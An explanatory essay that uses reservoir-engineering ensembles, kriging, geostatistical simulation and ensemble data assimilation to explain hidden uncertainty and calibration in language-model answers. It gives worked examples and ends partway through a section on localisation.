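# What reservoir-engineering ensembles teach about hidden uncertainty in AI predictions

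## Single forecasts, ensembles and the kinds of uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of models or outputs used together so that their differences indicate uncertainty. Reservoir engineers, who estimate how much oil or gas a field will yield and how fast, turned to ensembles because a single forecast came with no reliable sign of how wrong it might be. Machine-learning researchers build them for a similar reason. A neural network returns a prediction even for kinds of cases its training did not cover, and disagreement among several networks about a case is at least some reason to distrust all of them. Users of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, face the same difficulty when they have to decide whether to rely on a fluent answer.

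### The reservoir model and the base case

An oil reservoir is a body of porous rock, often kilometres across and kilometres underground, with oil, gas and water in its pores. A reservoir model represents that rock on a computer as a grid of cells. Each cell has a porosity (the share of the rock that is pore space), a permeability (how easily fluid passes through) and a saturation for each fluid (the share of the pore space it fills). A simulator then advances the grid through time in small steps. At each step it calculates how much fluid moves between neighbouring cells, given the pressure difference, the permeability and the fluid's viscosity, and tracks the mass that enters and leaves. The result is a production curve, which gives the volume of oil produced each year until the field closes.

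Nearly all of the cell values are guesses. Engineers can measure the rock directly only in and close to the wells they have drilled. In an example from Pyrcz's *Geostatistics Glossary* (2024), a gamma-ray log responds to about one metre of rock around the borehole. At that reach, logs from seven wells in a field of 20 square kilometres cover about 22 square metres in plan, or about a millionth of the area. Seismic surveys, which record sound reflected from underground layers, cover the whole field, but at low resolution, and they provide only indirect evidence of permeability. The wells are also a biased sample, because companies drill where they expect good rock. Pyrcz notes that samples typically cluster where the values are high.

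The simulator still needs a number in every cell. Traditionally, a team chooses the model of the rock it finds most plausible. Once the field has produced for a while, the team adjusts that model until the simulated rates and pressures resemble the recorded ones, a step known as history matching. This single best-estimate model, or the forecast from it, is called the base case. *Reserves definitions*, a page on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' PetroWiki, defines "best estimate" as the most realistic assessment if only a single result were reported. The people who decide on the investment see a single production curve. According to PetroWiki's *Production forecasting glossary*, such a forecast gives no quantitative information about how probable its outcome is, even where the engineers know the probability of each input.

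A team has to start with some assumption about the geology. *Exploring Uncertainty in Subsurface Modelling and Forecasting*, an article in the trade magazine GEO ExPro, argues that the mistake is treating this educated guess as a fact.

A base case with average values in its cells does not necessarily give an average forecast. Suppose oil has to flow through two blocks of rock in a row, and each block independently has an equal chance of a permeability of 10 or 1,000 units. The effective permeability of the pair is the harmonic mean, which the less permeable block dominates. The four equally likely combinations give effective permeabilities of 10, about 20, about 20 and 1,000, with an average of about 262. A modeller who puts the average value, 505, into both blocks gets 505, which is nearly twice the true average and at least 25 times the value for three of the four combinations. *Using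 Geostatistics to Aid in Reservoir Characterization*, an article in the Canadian exploration geophysicists' magazine *CSEG Recorder*, describes the same problem at full scale: extreme high and low values govern flow, the industry has tended to underpredict variability and overpredict continuity, and the resulting forecasts have usually been too favourable.

### Ensembles, percentiles and coverage

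The *Guideline for Ensemble Data Sharing* from Sodir, Norway's offshore regulator, describes ensemble-based modelling as the use of many models at the same time to quantify uncertainty about the subsurface. Each model is a member of the ensemble. In reservoir work, a member is normally a realisation, meaning one complete simulated version of the reservoir that agrees with the data and the assumed geology. Software can produce hundreds of realisations by changing the random numbers used in the simulation, but engineers have to set up separate scenarios to vary the geological assumptions.

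Suppose a company builds 200 members for an oil field and runs each one through the simulator to forecast production over the first four years, which gives it 200 totals instead of one. Of these totals, 20 are below 6 million cubic metres, 100 are below 8 million and 180 are below 11 million. These three values are the P10, P50 and P90, the levels that the outcome should fall below with a probability of 10%, 50% and 90%. The spread is how much the members differ from one another, and one measure of it is the distance from P10 to P90, here 5 million cubic metres. Machine learning commonly uses the standard deviation of the members' predictions, which *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives as the usual measure for ensembles.

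The labels are easy to misread in other petroleum documents, because many of them use the probability of reaching or exceeding a quantity, which makes P90 the low case and P10 the high one. Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues (2020), in *Production Forecasting*, had to reverse the labels in the Norwegian guidelines to get the order used here, with P10 as the low value.

Four years later the invented field has produced 5.2 million cubic metres, which is below the P10. This one result can't show whether the forecast was bad, because a range from P10 to P90 is supposed to miss one time in five. For that reason, according to PetroWiki, only the quality of a forecasting method can be established, and only after repeated use. So the company looks at ten of its fields and counts how many produced an amount between their own P10 and P90. The share that did is the coverage. It should be about 80%; if four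 of the ten fields fell inside their ranges, it was 40%. If the ranges were correct and the fields independent, four or fewer would fall inside only about six times in a thousand, so the company should suspect its method rather than bad luck.

Teams that use ensembles often still build a base case first and generate the members around it. Slides that Sodir published for a discussion among practitioners include the question of how to avoid anchoring on a base case so that it becomes the P50. If that happens, the P50 is the old single forecast relabelled, and the members on either side make it look better supported than it is.

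### How a language model produces one answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. (The units are really tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.) A program picks one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The answer grows in this way until the program picks a marker for the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken given the question and all the words before it:

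P(answer | question) = p(w₁ | question) × p(w₂ | question, w₁) × p(w₃ | question, w₁, w₂) × …

Suppose a user asks for the birth year of an obscure nineteenth-century engineer, and when it comes to the year, the network gives 45% to 1871, 35% to 1874 and 20% to 1869. The program draws 1871. The user sees a definite year, with no sign that 1874 was nearly as likely to appear. Two people who asked separately would get different years almost two times in three, but each would see only one. Many current systems write out long intermediate reasoning before the answer, so the year may be drawn much earlier, in a step the user never reads.

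This user is in a similar position to the manager with a single production curve. In both cases, alternatives existed or somebody could have generated them, but the person who had to act saw only one curve or one sentence.

Operators can also make the draw less random by lowering a setting called temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With T at 0.5, the three years get about 55%, 34% and 11%, and as T approaches zero the program almost always picks 1871. The answers become very consistent, although the network has no more information about the engineer than before.

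The 45% also can't be read as the chance that 1871 is correct. Rudner and Toner argue that because training rewards accurate outputs from classifiers, which are networks that choose among fixed options, there is no particular reason why a score of 99.9% should mean a better chance of being right than a score of 95%. A text model may also divide its probability between different wordings of the same answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are both correct replies to a question about the capital of France, but they begin with different words, so a split between them doesn't indicate uncertainty about the city.

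### Overconfidence and optimism

A forecast range can have the wrong width or the wrong centre, and Bratvold and colleagues test for these errors separately. Forecasters are overconfident if too many outcomes fall outside their stated ranges, and optimistic if their average forecast is more favourable than the average outcome.

Suppose the company with ten fields gives each the same range, 6 to 11 million cubic metres around a centre of 8. If three fields come in below 6, three above 11 and the average outcome is about 8, the company is overconfident but not optimistic, because its ranges are too narrow but it errs in both directions. If eight fields fall inside the range, two fall below it and the average outcome is 6.8, the company is optimistic, but its ranges are wide enough to hold the promised share of outcomes. The two faults can also occur together, as Bratvold and colleagues found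 in forecasts for Norwegian fields. Coverage alone does not always separate them, since a range of reasonable width in the wrong place will also miss often. Checking which side the misses fall on helps to tell them apart.

A language model is overconfident if, for example, only 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Such a model is poorly calibrated. Rudner and Toner explain calibration with the example of a medical classifier. If it is well calibrated, eight in ten of the retina scans to which it assigns an 80% probability of disease will show disease. A model can be optimistic only about a quantity for which higher or lower values are better, such as the time a job takes, and not about a birth year. If its estimates for a series of programming jobs average five days and the jobs actually average eight, it is optimistic, however wide or narrow the ranges it gives around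 its estimates.

Overconfidence and optimism need different remedies. Wider ranges correct overconfidence, and using more varied ensemble members is one way to get them. Adding members does not correct optimism if every member starts from the same favourable assumption.

### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatory uncertainty is variability that would remain even if one knew the right model. An engineer with a perfect map of the rock still could not forecast next March's production exactly, because pumps fail and equipment trips. Forecasters allow for these losses without knowing when they will happen. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more knowledge can in principle reduce it. For example, engineers may not know whether a fault between two wells blocks the flow of oil. The answer is fixed, and another well or a pressure test might reveal it.

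The rock between wells is fixed, but some geological writers call its unseen variation aleatory because a computer draws it at random. That randomness comes from the method. Pyrcz attributes the uncertainty to our ignorance, made worse by sparse sampling and measurement error.

When a language model is asked to name a fictional sea captain, the variation in its answers is aleatory. Many names would do, and a better-informed model would have no reason to settle on one. Uncertainty about the engineer's birth year is epistemic, because one year is correct and a model with better training could have learned it. The next-word probabilities can look exactly alike in both cases. An even split among three options is harmless for the captain's name, but for the birth year it means that at least two in three answers will be wrong. Any method that treats variation among answers as a warning has to distinguish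 these cases, or it will also flag harmless variation.

### Where the comparison is weak

A reservoir model encodes known physics, so the simulator will not create oil from nothing, even if the team has guessed the rock properties badly. A language model has learned patterns from text, and no comparable law limits the statements it can generate about the engineer.

It is also harder to establish whether a language model's answer is right than whether an oil production forecast is. Companies meter oil in cubic metres when they hand it over, and two engineers who disagreed about the forecast will accept the same reading. Competent readers may disagree about whether a model's summary of a court judgment or its advice about a medicine is correct. Even for simple facts, someone has to decide that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer before measuring how much a model's answers vary. Language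 models are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can test them on thousands of questions with known answers in an afternoon, while an oil company has a handful of fields and waits years for each outcome.

Both kinds of ensemble can agree on something false. Rudner and Toner warn that several members may give the same incorrect answer for some inputs, creating a false impression of confidence. Both kinds are also weakest at the extremes. A P10–P90 range leaves out a fifth of the outcomes by design, and good coverage doesn't show how bad those outcomes are. Petroleum forecasters call some extreme events "train wrecks", which PetroWiki's glossary defines as events with a probability below 10% that are large enough to push the P50 outside the P10–P90 range. PetroWiki adds that forecasters usually ignore events with a probability below 1%. That may be tolerable for a production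 budget, but a system that answers a million questions a day would produce a one-in-a-thousand failure about a thousand times a day.

AI researchers have three counterparts to the engineers' ensemble. They train a network several times from different random starts, sample one language model repeatedly, and compare the answers of separately developed models. How well do these methods expose errors in what language models write, and do any of them reveal the rare, severe failures that matter most to safety?

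## From one best map to many simulated maps

Reservoir engineers took the mathematics of their ensembles from mining. A mining company, like an oil company, samples its deposit at a few points and has to estimate the rest. According to PetroWiki, the South African mining engineer Danie Krige and the statistician H.S. Sichel developed a new way to make these estimates, and the French engineer Georges Matheron turned it into a general theory and named it kriging. Mines Paris' *Geostatistics History* dates Matheron's research centre in Paris to 1967. Kriging produces a single map that is the best possible by an exact definition, but it is a poor basis for forecasting flow, so engineers came to use many simulated maps for that instead.

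### The variogram and kriging

Rock properties at neighbouring points tend to be similar, and a variogram describes how the similarity fades with distance. For a property Z, such as porosity, an engineer takes all pairs of samples that lie a given distance and direction h apart and averages their squared differences:

2γ(h) = average of [Z(x + h) − Z(x)]²

Half of this quantity is the semivariogram, γ(h), although many engineers call that the variogram too. It is usually small for close pairs and rises with distance until it levels off at a distance called the range. Beyond the range, one value carries no information about the other. Pyrcz (2024), in *Simulation*, uses a range of 200 metres in one direction and 50 metres at right angles to it, which would suit long, narrow bodies of sand.

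If the average and the variance are the same across the field, the semivariogram also gives the covariance between the values at two points, C(h) = C(0) − γ(h), where C(0) is the variance of the property. The covariance is large when the two values tend to be above or below the average together.

Kriging estimates the property at an unsampled point x₀ from a weighted sum of nearby samples. The simplest version takes the field average m as given:

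Z*(x₀) = m + Σ λᵢ [Z(xᵢ) − m]

The weights λᵢ are those that make the expected squared error as small as possible. Journel (1989), in *Fundamentals of Geostatistics in Five Lessons*, derives them from a set of equations, one for each sample i:

Σⱼ λⱼ C(xᵢ − xⱼ) = C(xᵢ − x₀)

A sample gets more weight if it is closely related to the target (the right-hand side) and less if it mostly duplicates other samples (the left-hand side). The remaining expected squared error is the kriging variance, σ² = C(0) − Σ λᵢ C(xᵢ − x₀). Ordinary kriging, a common variant, doesn't need a known average and requires the weights to sum to one.

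Suppose porosity in a field averages 20% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. It is 25% at well A and 15% at well B. The correlation is 0.6 between A and the target cell, 0.3 between B and the target cell, and 0.25 between the two wells. The equations are λA + 0.25λB = 0.6 and 0.25λA + λB = 0.3, which give weights of 0.56 for A and 0.16 for B. The estimate is 20 + 0.56 × 5 − 0.16 × 5, or 22%. The kriging variance is 0.616 times the variance of the field, so the standard deviation of the error is about 3.9 points. In a cell far from both wells, the weights fall to zero and the estimate is 20%.

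### Why the best map is too smooth

Kriging pulls every estimate towards the average, and more strongly where data are sparse. In the version above, the kriged values have a variance of C(0) − σ², which is 38% of the real rock's variance for cells placed like the one in the example. Kriged maps mostly lack the very high and very low values, which govern flow. Journel calls these maps "notoriously smoothed" and adds that they look more variable near the wells and almost flat elsewhere, so a reader may mistake the layout of the wells for a pattern in the geology.

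*One Step at a Time* (Gómez-Hernández and Srivastava, 2021), a history by two of Journel's former students, describes a kriged map as the average of all the maps that fit the data. If a channel of permeable sand runs north of a well in half of those maps and south of it in the other half, the average shows a faint, broad band on both sides and no channel. Each cell holds the best guess for that cell alone, but the cells together form a rock that could not exist.

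### Two blocks in series

The earlier example shows how this affects a forecast. It has two blocks in a row, each equally likely to have a permeability of 10 or 1,000 millidarcies (the usual unit). The effective permeability of the pair is the harmonic mean of the blocks' permeabilities k₁ and k₂, which is 2 / (1/k₁ + 1/k₂).

| Permeability of the blocks | Probability | Effective permeability |
|---|---|---|
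| Both 1,000 | 1/4 | 1,000 |
| One 10, the other 1,000 | 1/2 | 19.8 |
| Both 10 | 1/4 | 10 |

The mean of these outcomes is about 262 (1,000/4 + 19.8/2 + 10/4), and the median is 19.8. When there is no well nearby, kriging assigns the average, 505, to both blocks and so gives the same excessive forecast of 505.

The map's value of 505 is the best estimate for each block, in that it has the smallest expected squared error. The forecast is wrong because flow through the pair isn't a linear function of the two permeabilities. Journel points out that for any nonlinear calculation that turns a map into a forecast, the average of the forecasts from many maps need not equal the forecast from the average map. If the two blocks lay side by side, so that fluid could pass through either, the effective permeability would be the ordinary average of the two values, and the mean map would give the correct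 mean forecast.

Using a different average does not solve the problem. Engineers often work with the logarithm of permeability, whose average here corresponds to 100 millidarcies. Entering 100 in both blocks gives a forecast of 100, which is neither the mean nor the median of the outcomes. A modeller who already knew that the mean was 262 could enter that value in both blocks and get the mean right, but the forecast would not show that a quarter of the outcomes are 10 and another quarter are 1,000.

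The forecast also depends on the correlation between the blocks. If it is 0.5, the blocks match three times in four instead of half the time, and the mean rises from 262 to about 384. If they always match, the mean rises to 505, although the actual outcome is always 10 or 1,000. The mean map is the same in all these cases, so a forecast made from it cannot reflect the difference.

The remedy is to calculate the result separately on each of many realistic maps and then average the results. Gómez-Hernández and Srivastava advise doing this for the time a dissolved substance takes to travel between two points underground, because a kriged map gives a very poor estimate of it. For the two blocks, 200 random pairs would produce about 50 outcomes of 10, 100 of 19.8 and 50 of 1,000. Their average would typically differ from the exact average of 262 by about 30.

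### Sequential Gaussian simulation

For a real field, the program has to generate maps that match the wells and vary as much as the rock does. Sequential Gaussian simulation, a common method, works like this:

1. The program converts the data to a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each value keeps its rank, so a porosity higher than 84% of the data becomes 1.0.
2. It arranges the empty cells in random order.
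3. At the first cell, it applies kriging to nearby data to get a mean and a variance, which define a normal distribution for that cell.
4. It draws one value at random from that distribution.
5. It adds the drawn value to the data, as though a well had found it there, and goes on to the next cell.
6. When every cell has a value, it converts the whole map back to the original units.
7. With a new seed, the number that starts the random draws, it repeats the process and produces another realisation.

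The random draw restores the variability that kriging removes. Adding each draw to the data keeps neighbouring cells consistent with each other. In the porosity example, suppose the values are already normally distributed and the program draws 17.5% for the cell with an estimate of 22% and a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The adjacent cell has correlations of 0.9 with the first cell, 0.55 with well A and 0.3 with well B. Its estimate would be 21.7% from the wells alone, but adding the drawn value to the data lowers it to 17.7%, with a standard deviation of only 2.2 points. Another seed might give 26% in the first cell, which would raise the estimate for the second. If the program drew each cell from the wells alone, high and low values would alternate at random and break up any connected path for the oil.

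The order of the cells matters in practice. Gómez-Hernández and Srivastava report that moving along the grid row by row left artificial stripes in the maps. The program also uses only some of the nearby values at each step, at most 20 data points and 20 simulated ones in Pyrcz's example, because using every value would be too slow on a large grid.

The method uses the chain rule of probability, under which the probability of a whole map is the probability of the first cell's value, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. The probability of a language model's answer is the same kind of product, with words in place of cells. In both cases, a new seed can lead to a different result, and an early draw influences every later one. Engineers choose the variogram and data that determine the map's probabilities, whereas a language model learns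 its probabilities from text.

Pyrcz notes that simulation gives up some local accuracy in return for realistic variation. If the model is right, the expected squared error of one realisation in a given cell is twice that of the kriged value, because the real rock and the simulated rock each differ independently from that value. A team that picked one attractive realisation as its base case would get a more realistic texture but a less accurate estimate for each cell. The benefit comes from running the simulator on many realisations.

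In *Non-Gaussian Data Expansion in the Earth Sciences*, Journel and Alabert (1989) compared such maps with a known answer. They used a slab of sandstone about 60 centimetres square, with 1,600 permeability measurements that showed clear diagonal bands. They kept 16 values at random locations and tried to rebuild the rest. Kriging gave a smooth map. A Gaussian simulation recovered the bands but with too much noise, since Gaussian models tend to scatter extreme values that are connected in real rock. A second kind of simulation, which modelled the connections between low values and between high values separately, did better. Journel and Alabert calculated their measures of spatial correlation from all 1,600 values, which an engineer working on a real reservoir would not have.

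They then deliberately rotated the bands of high permeability by 90 degrees. The resulting map was wrong but still matched all 16 samples exactly, so the samples could not have ruled it out. New seeds would have produced more maps with the same fault.

### From ore bodies to oil fields

In 1974, Journel published a way to simulate ore bodies. As Gómez-Hernández and Srivastava describe it, the method first generates an invented deposit with the right variogram, without using the samples. It then takes the invented values at the sample locations, applies kriging to them and calculates the error at every other point. Adding this error to the kriged map of the real deposit gives a realisation that matches the real samples. The technique then used for large grids could produce only Gaussian maps.

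Oil companies made little use of any of this until the mid-to-late 1980s, according to PetroWiki. Around then, Helge Haldorsen and others popularised a different approach, in which a program places whole geological objects, such as sand-filled river channels, in a background of shale. This approach suited the ancient river deposits under the Norwegian North Sea. *A two-stage stochastic model applied to a North Sea reservoir* (Damsleth, Tjølsen and colleagues, September 1990) presented one of the early applications to an actual field.

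Sequential simulation began in a class Journel taught at Stanford in autumn 1988. Srivastava, then a student, wrote a prototype over a weekend, and Gómez-Hernández developed it into a program that the two published in 1990. That first version simulated whether values fell above or below set thresholds. The Gaussian version followed, and in 1992 Clayton Deutsch and Journel published GSLIB, a geostatistics software library with a user's guide.

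Disappointing forecasts gave the industry a reason to adopt these methods. Hatløy (1994), in *Numerical Facies Modeling Combining Deterministic and Stochastic Methods*, attributes the incorrect production forecasts of the 1970s and 1980s largely to overly homogeneous reservoir models. A paper on the modelling tool *STORM* traces part of the problem to straight-line interpolation between wells some kilometres apart. But adoption was slow. *3D Stochastic Reservoir Modelling and Field Development Planning* (1999) reports that many teams still used over-simplified geological models and substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

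Later tools automated the whole sequence from geology to forecast. Equinor, the Norwegian state-controlled oil company, uses a system called Fast Model Update (FMU). A team enters its interpretation of the rock layers, the possible geological settings and the uncertainty in each. The software generates an ensemble of geological models, combines them at random with uncertain flow properties and operating conditions, and selects those that agree with past production. Equinor's *FMU Portal* describes the result as fully automated, ensemble-based modelling. FMU works with another Equinor program, the Ensemble based Reservoir Tool (ERT). Because the sequence is automated, the team can easily change an assumption and rerun everything when a new well comes in.

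### How far base cases persist

Accounts differ on how much the industry has changed. The GEO ExPro article that warned against treating an educated guess as fact also says the industry has moved on from single models. GEO ExPro's *Can we get more comfortable with uncertainty?* says careful treatment of underground uncertainty is rare, and attributes this to tight budgets, lack of time and distrust of "black box" software. JPT's *Beyond Perfection*, which cites an editorial from 2025, describes an industry fixated for decades on models that give one answer. The first two articles promote modelling software and the third comes from consultants who advise on it, so the people behind all three have something to gain from their version.

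The Norwegian guideline on sharing ensembles is better evidence that they are more than a curiosity, since companies probably wouldn't need common rules for exchanging them otherwise. Sodir published the second edition in June 2025, with contributions from 11 companies, including Equinor, Aker BP and ConocoPhillips. The guideline traces the idea of ensembles to the late 1980s but says there is still considerable debate about how to build one and which methods are valid.

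Aker BP, an oil company on the Norwegian shelf, says its strategy is to use ensembles for every field. *Ensemble Methodology on Edvard Grieg* (Durand, 2025) gives a timeline for the Edvard Grieg field that starts in 2015 and includes the removal of the reference case, or base case. The original model had badly undervalued the field. Estimated reserves doubled, and production stayed at its peak five years longer than planned. Later models could also mislead. One from 2018 had water pushing the oil up from below, but seismic data from the same year indicated that the water came in from the sides. This is a strong argument against relying on one model, but an ensemble could have missed it too if every member had water rising from below. Durand's slides also include single deterministic models, kept alongside the ensemble to test geological ideas.

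One reason to keep a single model is that a company builds only one set of equipment. Facilities engineers, who size the pipes and the processing plant, want definite rates of oil, gas and water. FORCE's *Cake & Discuss The Uncertainty Study* (2024), slides from an August workshop of a Norwegian industry forum, records their need for deterministic cases. One group of participants reported that companies typically had no standard way to design an uncertainty study. Haland's *Utilising ensembles into fully integrated network models* lists low, base and high cases as typical inputs to pipe-network models. These cases leave out part of the uncertainty, and Haland considers picking them from an ensemble less than ideal.

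No member of the ensemble is typical in every respect. A realisation with the median volume of oil in the ground may have an unusually high water flow, so a plant designed for it would have the wrong capacity. Choosing a representative member is even harder when the ensemble combines scenarios. Suppose half the members assume a small field of 40 to 60 million cubic metres and half assume a large one of 100 to 120 million. The median would fall between 60 and 100 million, and a model built to match it would represent neither scenario.

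Engineers also have to check their models. At a second FORCE workshop in November 2024, a speaker from Aker BP mocked ensemble presentations with a million realisations, cloud computing and a tidy probability curve for a "Nessie Field" that nobody had shown to exist. A geologist can go through one model layer by layer and plan wells on it, but doing so for hundreds is hardly practical. The speaker recommended keeping a reference case for checking and well planning.

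It also recommended using the reference case to anchor the ensemble's volumes, but an ensemble that has to agree with the reference case can't independently check it. The August workshop had treated anchoring as a danger. According to its slides, varying many inputs around a base case can widen the full range while concentrating most members near the middle, because independent changes rarely all push the same way. The base case then looks more certain than it is.

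## Fitting an ensemble to data and how its spread collapses

Past production data narrow down what a reservoir can be like, but quite different models can reproduce the same record for years before their forecasts diverge. After history matching, which fits the ensemble to that record, the ensemble is useful only if it still contains those different models. Fitting often removes them because the ensemble is too small or its members share an error. The forecast range then narrows without any gain in knowledge about the reservoir. Engineers call this ensemble collapse, and a version of it can also occur in ensembles of neural networks.

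### Many models for one history

The IC Fault Model, a tiny invented reservoir, shows the difficulty in its simplest form. Its six layers of sand alternate between high and low permeability. Water enters through a well at one end and pushes oil towards a producing well at the other. The layers have shifted along a fracture between the wells, called a fault, so high-permeability sand on one side may face either high- or low-permeability sand on the other. The only unknowns are the high permeability, the low permeability and the throw, which is the vertical distance of the shift. In *An analysis of history matching errors*, Tavassoli, Carter and King (2005) varied one of these at a time.

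Carter, Ballester and colleagues (2006), in *Our calibrated model has poor predictive value*, questioned the common assumption that a model fitted to measurements must have some power to predict. Scientific American's *Why Economic Models Are Always Wrong* recounts that Carter chose values for the unknowns, ran the model to produce a record, then discarded the values and calibrated the model afresh. The record contained no measurement error, and the model had exactly the right form. Erbaş and Christie (2007), in *How Does Sampling Strategy Affect Uncertainty Estimations?*, report that Carter's team tried 159,661 combinations of the three unknowns and that the best match was a very poor predictor. The true values would have matched the record perfectly, so the search must have missed them.

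Erbaş and Christie's tests on this reservoir suggest how that can happen. With both permeabilities at their true values, the model fits the history well at throws of about 7 to 10 feet, 23 to 29 feet and 44 feet, although the true throw is 10.4 feet. The fit also stays good as the low permeability rises from its true value of 1.3 to 6.8 millidarcies. They fitted models to three years of history and forecast the next seven, and some models that fitted the history almost exactly gave very inaccurate forecasts.

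How well a matched model forecasts depends heavily on whether the history includes water breakthrough, when injected water first reaches the producing well. Before then, the well produces almost only oil in every candidate model, so the record contains little information about how fast the water is travelling. When Erbaş and Christie ended the history before breakthrough, more of the well-fitting models had diverging forecasts than when they ended it later. Tabassum Tinni's 2020 Imperial College London thesis, *Forecasting errors from history matched reservoir models*, extended the work to larger reservoirs with randomly varying permeability. Forecasts were generally good if water had broken through during the matched period in both the reference reservoir and the model. Otherwise, they could go from good to very poor quite rapidly. Some moderately bad matches also gave good forecasts, depending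 on how far ahead the forecast ran.

The quality of the fit is therefore a weak guide to which model to trust, though ignoring the history would be worse. JPT's *Reservoir characterization* acknowledges that a good match doesn't ensure a reliable forecast, but calls forecasting without a reasonable match reckless and probably meaningless.

Keeping many good matches helps only if the search has found the different kinds of good match. Erbaş and Christie compared three automatic searches with the full set of 159,661 models, which gave a P10–P90 range of 49,700 barrels for total recovery. One search produced 1,700 models, 58% of them good fits, in four clusters. Its range was 6,500 barrels, about an eighth as wide. A broader run of the same search had a higher share of good fits, 67%, and a range of 36,800 barrels. The first run's range was narrow because it had missed some regions of possible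 models, and an engineer who saw only that run's good fits would have had no reason to suspect this.

Newer tools have not removed the ambiguity. *An ensemble of graph generative models for assisted history matching* (Shishaev, Shirokov and colleagues, 2026) uses trained neural networks to generate realistic models of the rock in Brugge, a partly synthetic test field with 30 wells. The paper still describes history matching as non-unique, because many realisations give equivalent overall production but differ substantially at individual wells.

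### The ensemble smoother, step by step

Bayes' theorem gives a rule for weighing the candidates. The probability of a model m once the data d are in is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) times the probability of the data if that model is right:

p(m | d) ∝ p(m) × p(d | m)

The result is the posterior. Monte Carlo methods can sample from it faithfully, but they typically need 10,000 to a million simulator runs, according to *Data assimilation for subsurface flow using latent diffusion model parameterization* (Di Federico, Teng and Durlofsky, 2026). One run of the paper's test model takes about ten minutes, so 100,000 runs one after another would take almost two years.

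Most teams settle for an approximation that needs a few hundred or a few thousand runs. The ensemble smoother with multiple data assimilation (ES-MDA), which Emerick and Reynolds introduced in 2013, is among the most popular, according to Ivey, Morzfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and accuracy-aware multiple data assimilation in a three step framework*. It works like this:

1. The team generates an ensemble of realisations from its geological assumptions, often about 100 of them.
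2. It chooses how many times to use the data, typically four, and a coefficient α for each pass. The values of 1/α have to add up to one, so with four equal passes α is 4.
3. The simulator runs every member through the historical period and produces simulated data dⱼ for member j.
4. The program calculates how the parameters and the simulated data vary together across the ensemble (C_MD) and how the simulated data vary among themselves (C_DD).
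5. It makes a slightly different copy of the real measurements for each member by adding random noise.
6. It updates every member with the formula below.
7. It repeats steps 3 to 6 for each remaining pass, and the simulator then runs the final members into the future.

mⱼ(new) = mⱼ + C_MD (C_DD + α C_D)⁻¹ (d_obs + √α eⱼ − dⱼ)

Here mⱼ holds the member's parameters, such as the permeability of every cell, and d_obs holds the measurements. C_D is the covariance of the measurement errors, and eⱼ is a random draw with that covariance. The last bracket is the gap between the measurements, perturbed by eⱼ, and the member's simulated data. The gain, which multiplies this gap, is in effect a regression slope. If members with higher permeability near a well tend to produce water earlier, and the real well produced water earlier than a member did, the formula raises that member's permeability near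 the well.

Take a single parameter with a prior mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so that its variance is 100. The simulated reading equals the parameter, and the one real reading is 110 with an error of 5. Bayes' theorem gives a posterior mean of 108 and a variance of 20. A large ensemble reaches the same answer in four passes with α at 4:

| Pass | Gain | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
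| Start | – | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 105 | 50 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 106.7 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 107.5 | 25 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 108 | 20 |

The coefficient α prevents double counting. Without it, the program would treat one reading as four independent ones and get a standard deviation of 2.4 (variance 5.9) instead of 4.5. *The Ensemble Kalman Inversion Race* (2025) describes a related family of methods that reuse the data at full strength. Their ensembles shrink with every pass until all the members sit on a single best-fitting point. That point may be useful as a base case, but the ensemble no longer indicates any uncertainty.

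In this example, one pass with α at 1 would have worked equally well, because the simulated reading is a linear function of the parameter. In a real simulator, doubling the permeability does not double the effect, and a straight regression line fitted across the whole prior can move members to badly wrong values. Smaller steps let the program refit the line as the ensemble moves. Ivey and colleagues note that large updates may give inaccurate or unphysical results, while small ones require more runs. If four passes are too few, the team has to start again with more and can't reuse the first attempt. Ivey and colleagues' version adjusts the step size as it goes, and it gave accurate results with a reasonable amount of computation in all their experiments, including a reservoir simulation.

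### Spread lost to chance correlations

The regression in ES-MDA relies on correlations measured across the ensemble, and in a small ensemble many of these arise by chance. With 100 members, two unrelated quantities typically show a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative. The program can't distinguish this from a weak real relationship, so it adjusts parameters that are unrelated to the data. Each such adjustment also reduces the parameter's spread.

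Suppose a team has an ensemble of 100 members and 50 measurements that are independent, noise-free and irrelevant to one parameter. The members differ from their average in at most 99 independent directions, and each exact measurement removes one of them. That parameter's variation points in a random direction among the 99, so on average it loses 50/99 of its variance, or about half. Its standard deviation falls to about 70% of the correct value, although the measurements contained no information about it. With 99 such measurements, it would have no spread left. Noise reduces the loss, and so does overlap between measurements, since a thousand daily readings from one well carry far less information than a thousand independent ones.

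Silva, Seabra and Emerick (2025), in *Mitigating Loss of Variance in Ensemble Data Assimilation*, measured the effect on a version of PUNQ-S3, a standard synthetic test reservoir. They matched 15 real parameters to 1,530 data and added five dummy parameters that had no influence on the simulation. A correct method would leave the dummies' variance untouched. They ran ES-MDA with four passes for several ensemble sizes, first without any correction and then with a correction based on machine learning:

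| Members | Correction | Variance kept by dummy parameters | Variance kept by real parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 13% | 3% |
| 100 | None | 35% | 9% |
| 200 | None | 59% | 14% |
| 5,000 | None | 97% | 24% |
| 50 | Machine learning | 87% | 42% |
| 100 | Machine learning | 97% | 33% |
| 200 | Machine learning | 97% | 32% |

The 5,000-member run is the best available reference. Compared with it, the uncorrected 50-member ensemble had lost nearly all the uncertainty that should have remained in the real parameters. The average mismatch with the data was 0.4 in all four uncorrected runs, so an engineer who checked only the fit could not have told the collapsed ensemble from the sound one.

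Teams rarely have the computing time to run 5,000 ensemble members. Operational work typically uses 50 to 200, according to Seabra, Mücke and colleagues (2025) in *Integrating Score-Based Diffusion Models with Machine Learning-Enhanced Localization for Advanced Data Assimilation*.

### Localisation

The standard remedy is localisation, which multiplies each entry of the gain by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor usually depends on distance, so a pressure reading has its full effect on the rock near its well, less effect further away, and none beyond a radius the team chooses. This prevents chance correlations from changing cells beyond that radius.

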